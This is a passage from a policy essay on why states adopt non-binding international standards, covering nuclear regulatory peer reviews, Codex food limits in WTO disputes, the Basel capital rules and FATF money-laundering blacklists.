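Self-assessment can reveal a gap before foreign reviewers see it. *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, an article on the treaty's third review meeting, reports that Slovenia treats its national report more as a self-assessment exercise than as an obligation to the other parties. This is the nearest thing to a documented case, but it doesn't identify a gap that Slovenia found and fixed. IRRS reports are a more promising source because, under the guidelines, reviewers should note when the host had already identified a problem.

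A regulator can also use a finding to ask its government for staff and money. EU states reported no difficulties with their regulators' budgets to the European Commission, but the Commission found calls for more work on funding in several IRRS results or regulators' own annual reports. A regulator may find it easier to raise the problem when foreign experts have already put it in writing.

The number of posts at Belarus's nuclear regulator roughly doubled after an international review team recommended more resources. This is the best example of a regulator gaining staff after a review, but Belarus was starting to build its nuclear plant and would have needed more people anyway.

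Britain may provide a clearer test of peer review. The team that visited in 2024 found that some British regulators could not recruit and keep enough specialists and inspectors, and that this was affecting their work. It recommended pay reform where necessary. The government has published a response, according to the UK government's *Nuclear and radiological safety*, but better evidence of the review's effect will be whether pay increases and inspectors stay.

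Reviews may also spread standards to the reviewers' own countries. Reviewers have to know the IAEA standards for their subject well, and they spend up to two weeks studying how another country applies them. Some presumably then change their own regulator's practice, which would not show up in any count of closed recommendations.

### Whether reviews cause the reforms

A government that plans to strengthen its regulator has good reason to invite a review because the recommendations will help it get the reform past a reluctant finance ministry or parliament. Some governments seem to accept IMF loans for a similar reason. A government that prefers a weak regulator can choose not to request a review. States that host missions are therefore probably more willing to reform than states that do not, and a high closure rate for recommendations among them is weak evidence of how the others would respond.

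States also control the timing of reviews. Two or three years' notice lets a regulator deal with its most embarrassing problems before the team arrives. The UAE moved to full enforcement just days before its 2011 review, which could mean that the prospect of a review speeds up reform, or that a state picks a date by which it expects to be ready. When China hosted its latest full review, it had not had a mission since 2016, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*.

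The review team starts from the host's self-assessment and action plan, which makes the effect of the review harder to isolate. If the team recommends fixing a problem that the host had already promised to fix, the fix may only show that the host kept its promise. A researcher could separate the review's effect from that of the host's own plans by comparing how often states resolve problems they had identified themselves with how often they resolve those that only the team noticed.

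No study appears to compare reviewed states with similar unreviewed ones. Such a study would have to measure something like staffing, legal powers or changes to regulations, since serious accidents are too rare to be a useful measure. It would also have to allow for differences in how much each government wanted reform, which would be hardest to measure.

Competition between states probably adds little pressure. Each IRRS report includes a warning not to use the number of findings as a measure of a country's safety system, and a statement that "comparisons of such numbers between IRRS reports from different countries should not be attempted." Such comparisons can mislead. Germany received six recommendations in 2019 and Britain 24, but Germany had left several subjects out of its review and was closing its last reactors.

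Without comparable scores, it is difficult to shame a government by comparing it with its neighbours. Unlike reviews of money-laundering controls, an IRRS mission also cannot put a country on a blacklist. A regulator that receives a poor report mainly risks embarrassment among its peers, and awkward questions from a lender such as EXIM if it reads the report.

### The European Union's compulsory reviews

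Peer review is mandatory in the EU. The nuclear safety directive requires each member state to assess its own regulator and national framework at least every ten years, and to invite an international peer review of the relevant parts. Member states had until July 2011 to put the rule into national law.

The directive does not specify the form of the review, although its preamble mentions the IRRS. The member states' regulators unanimously recommended using the IRRS to meet the requirement, and the European Commission helps pay for the missions. Because of this binding EU law, regulators in member states are usually reviewed against IAEA standards, which themselves remain non-binding.

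By March 2022, every EU member had hosted a mission, although the pandemic had caused two to miss the original timetable. All but three members had generally kept to the four-year interval for follow-ups. The second round is also on time. Belgium hosted full missions in 2013 and 2023, and Lithuania hosted one in 2016 and another in May 2026, publishing the report that July, according to VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026).

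The order in which states hosted these reviews gives some idea of which would have done so voluntarily. On the Commission's list, ten of the 12 countries that hosted a mission between 2011 and 2014 had working nuclear power plants, compared with only four of the 16 later hosts. Those four include Britain, which was still an EU member when it hosted its review in 2019. The later hosts also included Cyprus, Denmark, Luxembourg and Malta, which have no nuclear power but use radiation sources in places such as hospitals. Such countries have less reason to spend months on a self-assessment, and some would probably never have asked for a review without the duty. Countries with reactors seem to have needed less pressure, and several EU states had used the IRRS before the directive existed.

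Compulsory reviews take up staff time at regulators that may already be short of people. EU states must also host an international review of radioactive waste management every ten years. A Slovak official called the combination of reviews a challenge, according to the IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*. The IAEA has cut the self-assessment questions by 75%, and workshop participants wanted narrower missions for countries that have already had two full reviews.

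The duty that EU law places on member states is also limited. The host state decides whether to carry out the IRRS recommendations, and some EU states do not send their reports to the Commission, although the directive requires it.

The EU also runs a second type of review, which examines one technical subject across many countries. The first, in 2017 and 2018, covered the ageing of reactors. Sixteen EU states took part, as did Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, even though the directive does not bind them. The reviewers compared the countries with a level of performance defined for the exercise, not directly with IAEA standards, and the EU states then published action plans. Peer review can evidently promote whichever standard its organisers choose.

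The EU's peer review rule brought in countries that might not have volunteered, but the effect of review is still hard to isolate there because the same directive also obliges members to give their regulators independence, money and qualified staff. When an EU government closes an IRRS recommendation on one of these subjects, it may be responding to the reviewers or obeying EU law, and the 86% closure rate includes both cases.

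## Food safety standards and the protection they give in trade disputes

Food safety standards offer governments firmer protection than IAEA standards do, because a binding trade agreement sets out what a government gains by following them. A government that follows an IAEA standard, as Japan did at Fukushima, can only hope that a court will treat this as evidence of care.

The standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), a joint body of the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). Since 1963 its member governments have agreed on hundreds of standards, guidelines and codes of practice, and thousands of limits on additives, contaminants and chemical residues, according to FAO's *Understanding international harmonization of pesticide maximum residue limits with Codex standards* (2020). A maximum residue limit is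 the largest amount of a pesticide or veterinary drug that a food may contain. Independent scientists assess the risk and propose a limit, a committee of governments reviews it, and the Commission adopts it, normally by consensus.

Codex limits are voluntary. Before 1995, a government could notify Codex that it accepted them, but few did. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (1993) noted that only about 10% of its members had notified it of acceptances under its revised procedures for pesticide limits. Actual use was probably higher, since a government could apply a limit without notifying Codex.

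### What Article 3 offers

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work in January 1995, administers agreements that limit how far its members can restrict trade. One of them, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement), covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as contaminated food and imported pests. Each member may choose how much protection it wants, but it needs scientific evidence for its rules, and another member whose exports suffer can bring a case against those rules.

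Article 3 gives Codex standards their weight in these cases:

- Article 3.1 requires members to base their rules on international standards where these exist, unless the Agreement provides otherwise.
- Under Article 3.2, a rule that conforms to an international standard counts as necessary to protect health. There is also a presumption that it is consistent with the SPS Agreement and with the WTO's general rules on trade in goods.
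- Article 3.3 permits stricter rules if there is a scientific justification, or if they follow from a level of protection that the member has chosen in line with the Agreement's provisions on risk assessment. A scientific justification exists if the member has examined the available evidence and determined that the international standard would not achieve its chosen level of protection.

If Codex allows 10 micrograms of a drug per kilogram of beef, a country that sets the same limit can turn away beef containing 20 micrograms, and the exporter's government will struggle to challenge the decision. A country that bans beef with any trace of the drug needs a risk assessment that supports the ban. If the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets the country act provisionally while it looks for more. Article 5.8 also requires the country to explain its reasons if an affected exporting country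 asks.

These provisions make Codex standards less voluntary than the IAEA's. Codex cannot bind states, but Article 3.1 imposes a treaty duty, and how strict that duty is depends on what "based on" means.

### The beef hormones dispute

One trade dispute concerned growth hormones for cattle. The European Community, which later became part of the EU, had banned their use since 1988 and applied the ban to imported meat, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1995).

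In July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered draft limits for five growth hormones. EU governments wanted to wait for a scientific conference that the European Community was organising for later that year. The Commission rejected the delay by 31 votes to 28, then adopted the limits by 33 to 29, with seven abstentions. Fewer than a quarter of Codex's members voted for the limits. The United States had requested a secret ballot for the final vote. The European Community's observer called the secrecy regrettable and warned that the Community might rethink its participation in Codex, but several EU governments dissociated themselves from that warning.

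The United States and Canada then challenged the EU's ban at the WTO. In August 1997 a WTO panel found three breaches, according to the University of Reading. The EU had no risk assessment to support the ban, and its level of protection was inconsistent with the level for other substances that posed the same risk. It had also failed to base the ban on the Codex standards, which the panel considered mandatory.

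In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (January 1998), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a rule can be "based on" a standard while adopting only some of its elements. It rejected the panel's view that "based on" means "conform to", which would have required members to match every Codex limit unless they could justify an exception. A rule that adopts only some elements satisfies Article 3.1 but does not earn the presumption of consistency in Article 3.2. The Appellate Body also held that members have a right to choose a higher level of protection. The complaining country must therefore present evidence of a breach before a country that departs from Codex has to defend its rule.

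The EU still lost, because the Appellate Body upheld the finding on risk assessment. The EU had relied on studies showing that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but the studies did not examine the risk from residues in meat from treated cattle.

The duty to have a risk assessment applies whether or not Codex has set a limit. The dispute also covered a sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, for which Codex had no standard, and the EU lost on that hormone too. The 1995 Codex vote may therefore have affected the result less than the struggle over it suggests.

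The EU kept its ban after the ruling. In 1999 the United States received permission to impose 100% duties on US$116.8 million of EU exports a year, and Canada on C$11.3 million, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*. The EU adopted a new directive in 2003, which it said had a thorough scientific basis, and later challenged the continued sanctions. In the WTO's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the Appellate Body let the sanctions stand without deciding whether the new directive complied with the SPS Agreement. The United States and the EU settled in 2009, with the EU opening a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle and keeping its ban.

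### What a state gains and what it risks

After the 1998 ruling, a state's position depends on how closely its rule follows the standard.

| National rule | What the SPS Agreement requires | Position in a WTO case |
|---|---|---|
| Conforms to the Codex standard | Nothing further on the science unless the presumption fails | The complaining country must overturn a presumption in the state's favour |
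| Based on the standard but different in part | Scientific evidence and a risk assessment | No presumption either way; the complaining country must present its case first |
| Stricter than the standard | A risk assessment that supports the stricter level | As above, but the state loses if it cannot produce the assessment |

The main benefit of conforming to a Codex standard is that the state can rely on Codex's scientific work instead of paying for its own. A state that departs from the standard risks losing a trade dispute and having to choose between changing its rule and accepting duties on its exports. The EU could afford to keep a popular ban and accept the duties, but a small country that depends on a few export products might not be able to.

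The SPS Agreement thus gives states a legal reason to adopt Codex standards, but the reason is weaker for states that can assess risks themselves. A large food regulator does these assessments anyway, so setting a stricter limit may take little extra work. For a ministry with a handful of toxicologists, copying the Codex limit may be the only practical way to meet the Agreement's scientific requirements.

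### Whether national limits moved towards Codex

If the Agreement had a strong effect, national limits should have moved towards Codex values after 1995. The best evidence on veterinary drugs comes from a single point in time, so it cannot show whether they did. In *Are veterinary drug maximum residue limits protectionist?*, Okunola, Dennis and Beghin used a 2020 database covering 406 drugs and 88 countries, in which each limit applies to one drug in one product, such as amoxicillin in beef liver. They compared national limits with the Codex limit where there was one, and otherwise with the median of the countries' own limits.

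| National limit compared with the reference value | Codex limit exists | No Codex limit (median used) |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 88% | 65% |
| Stricter | 8% | 9% |
| Laxer | 3% | 19% |
| Unknown | 1% | 7% |

So national limits agree much more often where Codex has set a value. But Codex may find it easier to set limits for drugs on which governments already agree, and a median is only a rough substitute for a standard. The 88% also includes some countries with no limit of their own. For example, a country without a limit counts as complying if Codex considers the drug too safe to need one.

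The share of stricter limits is almost the same in both columns, although stricter limits are the ones that can lead to a WTO case. The columns differ mainly in their shares of laxer and unknown limits. This suggests that fear of litigation is not the main reason countries follow Codex on veterinary drugs, and that many use it to fill gaps in their own knowledge.

The evidence on pesticides is less favourable to Codex. FAO compared the rules of 19 major rice-producing and trading economies with 82 Codex limits for pesticides in rice. Most of the developing countries relied strongly on Codex, and some matched it completely. The other economies usually matched fewer than 25% of the limits. FAO counted only identical values as matches, so a country with no limit for a pesticide did not match Codex unless it deferred to the Codex value. This counting method may explain part of the contrast with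 veterinary drugs.

Pesticide limits seem to have moved away from Codex. According to *Retreat from Harmonization*, countries in the 1990s in practice used Codex limits or, where none existed, accepted the exporting country's limit. Many later set their own. Yeung, Kerr and colleagues (2018), in *Declining harmonization in maximum residue levels for pesticides*, found that this shift did not improve food safety and sacrificed some of the benefits of trade.

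The resulting gaps can be very large. Codex recommends a limit of 15 parts per million for the insecticide carbaryl on mandarins, while the EU allows 0.01, according to Welthungerhilfe, a German aid organisation. The EU does not permit this use of carbaryl. Regulators often set a default limit for pesticides they have not approved, usually at the smallest amount a laboratory can reliably measure. A limit set this way can therefore be 1,500 times stricter than the Codex value even if no one has found the fruit to be that much more dangerous.

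FAO also compared how Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan and the United States assess pesticides. Many differences in method had little effect on their overall conclusions about safety. Their pesticide limits differed partly because regulators used different data and described the crops differently. They still set their own limits, and the SPS Agreement evidently did not lead them to adopt Codex's.

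### Why states with few experts copy Codex

Setting a residue limit requires studies of how toxic a substance is, how much of it remains in the food and how much of that food people eat. A regulator would have to repeat parts of this work for each drug and each edible tissue. Okunola and colleagues report that some countries lack the expertise and defer to Codex or to another country.

Food standards are a stronger case of borrowed expertise than nuclear standards, for which most of the technical detail came from vendor countries. A Codex limit is itself the technical detail, a number that a government can copy into its law and a laboratory can test for. But a country that copies the limit may lack a laboratory to test for it, so the limit may go unenforced.

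The legal protection probably matters less to poorer states, because an exporting country has little reason to spend years on a WTO case over a small market. Poorer states have a strong interest in the limits their own customers apply, but following Codex standards does not guarantee them entry to those markets. A mandarin grower selling to Europe, for example, has to meet the European limit. Some countries adopt EU or American limits for veterinary drugs, perhaps because of this market pressure as well as trust in those regulators.

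### Fights over the content of standards

The SPS Agreement also gave states a reason to stop Codex from adopting standards they disliked. Exporters want a limit that their products can meet, because this helps them challenge other countries' bans. Countries with bans would rather have no Codex standard.

Some governments saw this immediately. At the 1995 session, France reserved its position on standards for cereal and legume products because their optional provisions could serve as a reference in the WTO. The EU also won a vote, 33 to 31, to delay a decision on bovine somatotropin, a hormone that increases milk production. Governments had still not agreed on a standard 20 years later, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). The campaign group Consumer Reports welcomed an earlier failure to adopt limits for the hormone because it left countries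 freer to exclude milk products from treated cows.

The closest vote concerned ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Codex's scientific advisers had found the proposed limits safe, including 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle and 40 per kilogram of liver. Opponents mainly raised consumer concerns unrelated to the science, according to the US delegation's account of the meeting, the USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). This time the EU asked for a secret ballot, the procedure the European Community had complained about in 1995. Members voted 68 to 64 to hold a vote on the limits, then adopted them by 69 to 67. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* adds that seven members abstained.

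Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the decision a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests, because a Codex limit would make it easier to challenge bans elsewhere. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported that EU farm ministers deplored the decision that October and stressed that the EU's ban also covered imports.

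At the same 2012 session, a dispute also began over zilpaterol, another growth promoter. The EU and others opposed starting a scientific review of it, arguing that the EU would block any resulting limit. The review went ahead, and Codex adopted limits by a vote in 2023, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

Resistance also came from outside Europe. At another session, a WTO representative told the Codex Alimentarius Commission that a text would probably have the same effect under WTO rules whether or not it was called a standard. Members then adopted a set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16, over objections from the United States and four other countries.

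The SPS Agreement did not create all these conflicts, since the European hormone ban was older than the WTO. Most of Codex's work also remains uncontroversial. The 2012 session adopted more than 270 pesticide limits and 150 provisions on food additives, and the American report mentions no votes on them. But giving the standards legal weight made their adoption matter more on the few subjects where governments already disagreed. Under Article 3, a standard that passed by two votes has the same force as one that every member supported, even though a narrow majority is much less persuasive to a reluctant government or its citizens.

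### The parallel rule for other products

A separate WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, covers technical regulations for products generally, including food labelling and quality rules that are not about safety. Article 2.4 requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for these regulations. Members may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim, for example because of their climate or a fundamental technological problem.

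Article 2.5 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) gives protection similar to that in the SPS Agreement. A regulation is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows the relevant international standard and serves an aim listed in the TBT Agreement, such as health, safety or environmental protection. Another member can try to rebut this presumption. The presumption is narrower than the one for food safety rules because it does not cover other obligations, such as the duty not to discriminate between trading partners.

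The SPS Agreement names Codex, so there is rarely doubt about whose food safety standards count. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade has no list of recognized standard-setters, so a government that relies on a standard may first have to show that the body that issued it qualifies as an international one.

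## Bank capital and anti-money-laundering standards

Two of the main sets of international standards for banks have spread to well over a hundred states, although no treaty like the SPS Agreement gives them legal weight. The Basel rules specify how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses. The recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cover money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime, and the financing of terrorism.

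A failing bank or a transfer to a terrorist can do harm in other countries, as a physical accident can. The standards on bank capital and money laundering are non-binding, and so many states have adopted them that researchers can study the reasons statistically. There has been little such research on nuclear standards, presumably because far fewer countries run reactors.

### What the Basel rules require

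The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, wrote the capital rules. A few rich countries set it up in 1974, and it later admitted large emerging economies such as Brazil, China and India.

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. The Basel Committee's first accord, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Loans to companies generally counted in full, home mortgages at half their value, and loans to rich countries' governments at zero. A bank with $100 million in each category therefore had $150 million in risk-weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital.

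Basel II, published in 2004, made the weights more detailed and let large banks calculate them with their own statistical models if the regulator approved. Basel III, published in 2010 after the global financial crisis, calls for banks to hold more and better capital, and enough easily sold assets to get through a month of heavy withdrawals.

The Basel Committee designed its standards for its members' large international banks. A country with a few small banks has little use for a rule on banks' internal risk models, and its regulator may have no staff who can check such models.

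### Why states outside the Committee adopted the Basel rules

Countries with no seat on the Basel Committee have also adopted its rules. *Basel Standards and Developing Countries* (Beck, Dafe and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. Ninety had at least partly implemented Basel II or were doing so, and 81 had taken steps towards at least one component of Basel III.

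These figures are a generous measure of adoption, because jurisdictions reported their own progress and a country that had begun work on one component of Basel III counted the same as one that had nearly finished. Even so, they show that few regulators thought they could ignore the rules altogether.

Ho (2002) used data on 107 countries to study why states implemented the 1988 Basel Accord. Market forces partly explained implementation, which Ho takes as evidence that states follow international rules to protect their reputations. One of his most robust findings was that democracies were more likely to implement the accord. He also found some evidence that corruption and divided government made implementation less likely.

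The effect of democracy does not clearly match any of the five explanations. Ho connects it to the theory that democratic governments are more inclined to respect international law, which is closest to the legitimacy explanation. But democracies also tend to be richer and have better-staffed regulators, and it is difficult to separate these factors completely by comparing countries.

Ho's results give less support to the idea that governments learn from experience. Countries that had suffered a banking crisis were less likely to implement the accord, even though their governments would seem to have the most reason to want better rules. One possible explanation is that banks are short of capital after a crisis, so a rule requiring more of it is most expensive then.

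Beck and colleagues used cross-country statistics and case studies to examine why regulators in developing countries adopted the later standards, Basel II and III. They found that regulators had several motives besides choosing the best technical solution. These motives helped outweigh the drawbacks of the rules, which are costly to implement and poorly suited to the risks that banks face in many poorer countries.

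Politicians in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda promoted Basel II and III to impress foreign investors, as part of plans to turn their countries into financial centres. An investor in London cannot easily judge the quality of bank supervision in Kigali, but can recognise the name of the standard.

Large Nigerian banks supported adopting international standards at home because they were expanding into other countries and wanted to reassure regulators there that they were properly supervised. Nigerian regulators were more hesitant, fearing that upgrading the rules quickly could endanger weaker local banks. So pressure to adopt standards can come from the regulated firms themselves, at least from those that expect to gain on their smaller rivals.

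Regulators also wanted to work with their counterparts abroad. When Vietnam opened up to foreign banks, its regulators saw the Basel standards as a common language for supervising those banks jointly with their home regulators. In the West African Economic and Monetary Union, the regional banking commission planned an ambitious adoption of the standards, encouraged by other regulators and the IMF. Most banks there did little cross-border business and showed little enthusiasm for the plan.

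The IMF and the World Bank are supposed to review countries' financial systems against a much more basic set of Basel principles, but Beck and colleagues found that they also encouraged adoption of Basel II and III, sometimes with explicit recommendations. A regulator that hopes for IMF support may find such advice hard to refuse.

The wish to borrow expertise explains adoption less well here than it does for food standards. A Codex limit saves a small regulator from doing the science, but the advanced parts of Basel II require expertise that a small regulator doesn't have. Kenya's central bank therefore implemented the standard approach of Basel II, left out the internal models, and wrote liquidity rules that were simpler than Basel III's but arguably suited Kenyan banks better. Regulators outside the Basel Committee can be selective in this way because they aren't subject to its peer reviews,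 and Beck and colleagues recommend that more of them do so.

### How a bank can meet the ratio on paper

A bank's capital ratio depends on how much the bank says its loans are worth. Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion to companies and has $80 million of capital, exactly the 8% minimum. If borrowers will never repay $50 million of those loans, the bank should write that amount off, which reduces its capital to $30 million and its ratio to about 3.2%. But if the regulator lets the bank keep valuing the loans in full, it still reports 8%, and the country's law matches the Basel text either way.

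Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all adopted the 1988 accord and provide examples of such paper compliance. In 1998, when falling share prices were reducing Japanese banks' capital, Japan let the banks value their shares at the purchase price instead of the lower market price. This improved their reported capital ratios without making the banks safer.

Some governments adopt bank capital standards but don't enforce them, because enforcement does the most economic harm in a crisis, when it is most needed. A bank that admits its losses has to raise capital, lend less or close, and each of these hurts an economy already in trouble. Walter found this mock compliance in four countries after the Asian crisis, including South Korea.

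Paper compliance occurred among both members and non-members of the Committee that wrote the accord. Japan had a seat when the accord was written, South Korea joined only in 2009, and Taiwan has never been a member. Helping to write a standard evidently doesn't guarantee that a government will enforce it.

The 2015 survey recorded which rules a country had or was preparing, but not how honestly its banks valued their loans. A study that counts only adoption would probably overstate how much investors' opinions affect what banks do, because investors can see the rules much more easily than the loans.

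### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

FATF puts far more effort into checking countries that did not write its rules. The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other states created it in 1989, at first to deal with drug money. Morse, a political scientist and former FBI analyst, explained in a 2023 talk on her book *The Bankers Blacklist* that the United States had criminalized money laundering and did not want its banks disadvantaged against foreign banks with laxer rules. By the time of the talk, FATF had 39 members, including nearly all the strategically important economies. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its standards.

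The anti-money-laundering standards consist of 40 recommendations to states. These include criminalising money laundering and terrorist financing, setting up an office to receive reports of suspicious transactions, and requiring banks to check who their customers are and look more closely at the riskier ones.

FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluations, which resemble the IAEA's reviews of nuclear regulators but end in ratings. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, describes the procedure. A team of about five experts, with at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement, studies the country's rules and then visits for around ten working days. The team and the country spend at least 27 weeks on the report before FATF's plenary meeting discusses it and decides the final wording. The report rates how far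 the country's laws meet the recommendations and how well those laws work.

A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for listing. It gets time to improve, and if it makes too little progress, FATF names it in public. FATF updates two lists every February, June and October:

- The grey list contains countries under increased monitoring. According to FATF (2026), such a country has committed itself to an action plan for fixing its weaknesses by agreed dates.
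- The black list contains high-risk countries that have done too little or refuse to cooperate. FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against them, but Morse says it has really done so only for Iran and North Korea.

In June 2026, FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to its grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia after visits to both. That month's list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), ranges from Monaco to Yemen. Morse thinks this mixture is part of the list's power, because a middle-income country with ordinary gaps in its laws appears beside countries that everyone considers dangerous.

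### How banks can turn a list into pressure

FATF's grey list does not restrict transactions. Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks penalize the listed countries. Regulators can fine a bank that fails to check its customers properly, and such fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. Banks therefore want a defensible way to decide which customers are risky. A customer's country is an obvious criterion, and FATF provides a ready-made list.

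Customers in a listed country then face more questions, slower payments and higher charges, and some banks may stop serving them. Local banks lose business and ask their government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do. Morse found that national banking associations were often the ones to alert the government, because many senior politicians had never heard of FATF.

In the Philippines, one of her examples, lending by foreign banks changed little when the country first went on the grey list but dropped sharply after FATF threatened it with a worse listing. Sending money home became more expensive for Filipinos working abroad, and the companies handling those transfers pressed for new laws. Turkey reacted slowly even to being listed, but changed its laws after FATF threatened to suspend its membership.

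Morse finds that in 2009 about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed had a strong law against terrorist financing, and none of those it later listed did. Within 60 months of listing, almost all listed countries had one. An unlisted country had about a 25% chance of adopting one over the same length of time.

She also says that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law. The two comparisons agree if this means eight times more likely in any given month. A country with a 25% chance of adopting a law within 60 months has a 75% chance of not adopting one. Raising its monthly rate eightfold reduces that 75% to 0.75^8, or about 10%, so about 90% of listed countries would adopt a law in that time.

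These figures show a strong association, but some of it was inevitable because FATF listed countries for having weak laws and they could leave the list by passing better ones, while many unlisted countries faced no deadline. Other countries may have passed laws early to stay off the list. Counting them as unlisted would make the threat of listing look less effective than it was.

### What a listing costs

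If Morse is right about the mechanism, money should stop flowing to listed countries. Researchers have tested this repeatedly, with quite different results.

She estimated that listing reduced what a country's banks and firms owed to foreign banks by about 14% between 2010 and 2015. Her calculation covered only ten of the 47 countries that FATF had listed, because data were missing for many countries. When other researchers ran a simpler version with all 47 and another 88 that were never listed, the effect shrank to less than 3% and could easily have been due to chance. They also found no reliable effect on foreign investment or World Bank aid.

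That doesn't prove listing is harmless. A further estimate used data up to 2020 and a method better suited to countries joining the list at different times. Its margin of error ran from a 35% fall in foreign bank lending to a 26% rise, so Morse's 14% remains possible.

Newer work mostly supports her. Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They estimated how flows changed in the quarters around a listing, and separately looked for a sudden jump when FATF published its decision. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million in a quarter. Outflows changed less. When countries left the list, they recovered only 40% to 70% of what they had lost, perhaps because banks find it easier to end a relationship than to rebuild one.

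The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found a much larger effect. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, according to *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

| Estimate | What it measures | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | Debts to foreign banks, 2010–2015 | About 14% lower |
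| The same model with more countries | Debts to foreign banks | No clear effect |
| Payment messages between banks | Number of payments received from abroad | 7–10% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows | Lower by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | Lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The estimates measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. In the payment data, which Lagarda and Verastegui cite from earlier research, less money arrives but about as much leaves as before, the same asymmetry as in their own results. One would expect this if foreign banks were becoming more cautious about new business with the country.

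Researchers also disagree about how banks use the list. Lagarda and Verastegui say that many banks have automated systems that rank countries by risk and typically update the rankings when FATF publishes its decisions. Compliance specialists have given a different impression in interviews. A large bank may screen customers against hundreds of lists and buy detailed data on individual clients, which makes a list of whole countries seem crude. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 13 global banks, has a standard questionnaire for checking other banks. Nine of its 107 questions mention FATF, but none asks about the lists.

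Being listed seems most likely to cause a moderate loss of inflows, mainly in the countries that depend most on foreign finance. Lagarda and Verastegui found the loss mainly in emerging and developing countries and in those more open to trade and capital. But the threat can work even if the loss is small, as long as governments expect a large one. Many officials do, and they change their laws before anyone has measured the damage. This pressure could weaken if governments came to believe that banks ignore the list.

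### Whether states were pressed or persuaded

Before the current lists existed, the political scientist Jason Sharman argued that developing states adopted these rules more because of power than choice. His *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008) draws on interviews with officials and identifies three mechanisms.

The most obvious reason states adopt anti-money-laundering standards is direct coercion, above all the threat of being blacklisted. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) first used a blacklist in 2000. In a later book, Sharman reports an official's remark that the prospect of being blacklisted concentrated minds like "a gun to the head".

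In mimicry, governments copied the rules because respectable states had them, whether or not their own countries had much money laundering. In competition, the third mechanism, a small financial centre adopts the rules to avoid losing investors to rivals with a better reputation. Sharman sees power in both mechanisms because rich states had largely defined what a respectable financial centre was, even though adopting the rules for these reasons looks more like a free choice.

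The rival account is that officials gradually came to see money laundering as a serious problem and FATF's recommendations as a sensible way to tackle it. In its early years, FATF relied on peer review and on studies of how criminals move money, and its members rejected blacklists. States could learn even from the grey list, since FATF publishes the specific weaknesses that each listed country needs to fix.

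The timing is hard to explain by learning alone. The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave governments a clear lesson. They cost between $300,000 and $500,000 to carry out, and most of the hijackers' money passed through ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged as suspicious. That month, the UN Security Council also ordered all states to make terrorist financing a crime. Yet by 2009, according to Morse, only about 20 countries had strong laws against it. The new lists came into use in February 2010, and by 2015 more than 100 countries had such laws.

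A non-binding standard with a public list seems to have achieved more than a binding order from the Security Council. But this recommendation is an imperfect example of voluntary adoption, because the order already obliged states to do what it recommends. Most of FATF's other recommendations, such as its detailed rules on checking customers, are a better test, but Morse's figures do not cover them.

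Morse found that countries complied fastest when cross-border banking mattered most to them. This pattern also points to pressure, since learning alone does not easily explain why states with more foreign banking to lose would comply faster. It fits the test for coercion that Simmons and colleagues set. The coercers would be FATF's members, using the list to apply pressure, led by the United States, which wanted other countries' banks to follow the same rules as its own.

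Powerful states could delay adopting the standard. Germany and Brazil, both FATF members that were never on the list, were slower to pass comprehensive laws than some of the listed countries, although neither can have lacked information about the standard.

Learning probably still had some influence, especially on how countries wrote their laws once they had decided to act. Some banks in emerging economies also adopted stricter checks than their governments required, but Morse again attributes this to fear, in this case of being cut off from the global financial system.

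### Whether adoption is still voluntary

Both standards rely on market opinion, but a state gains by adopting the Basel rules, while it loses by failing to adopt FATF's.

| | Basel rules | FATF recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks states that did not write them | The Committee does not | Evaluators from FATF or a regional body |
| What adoption brings | A better name with investors and foreign regulators | Staying off the list, or getting off it |
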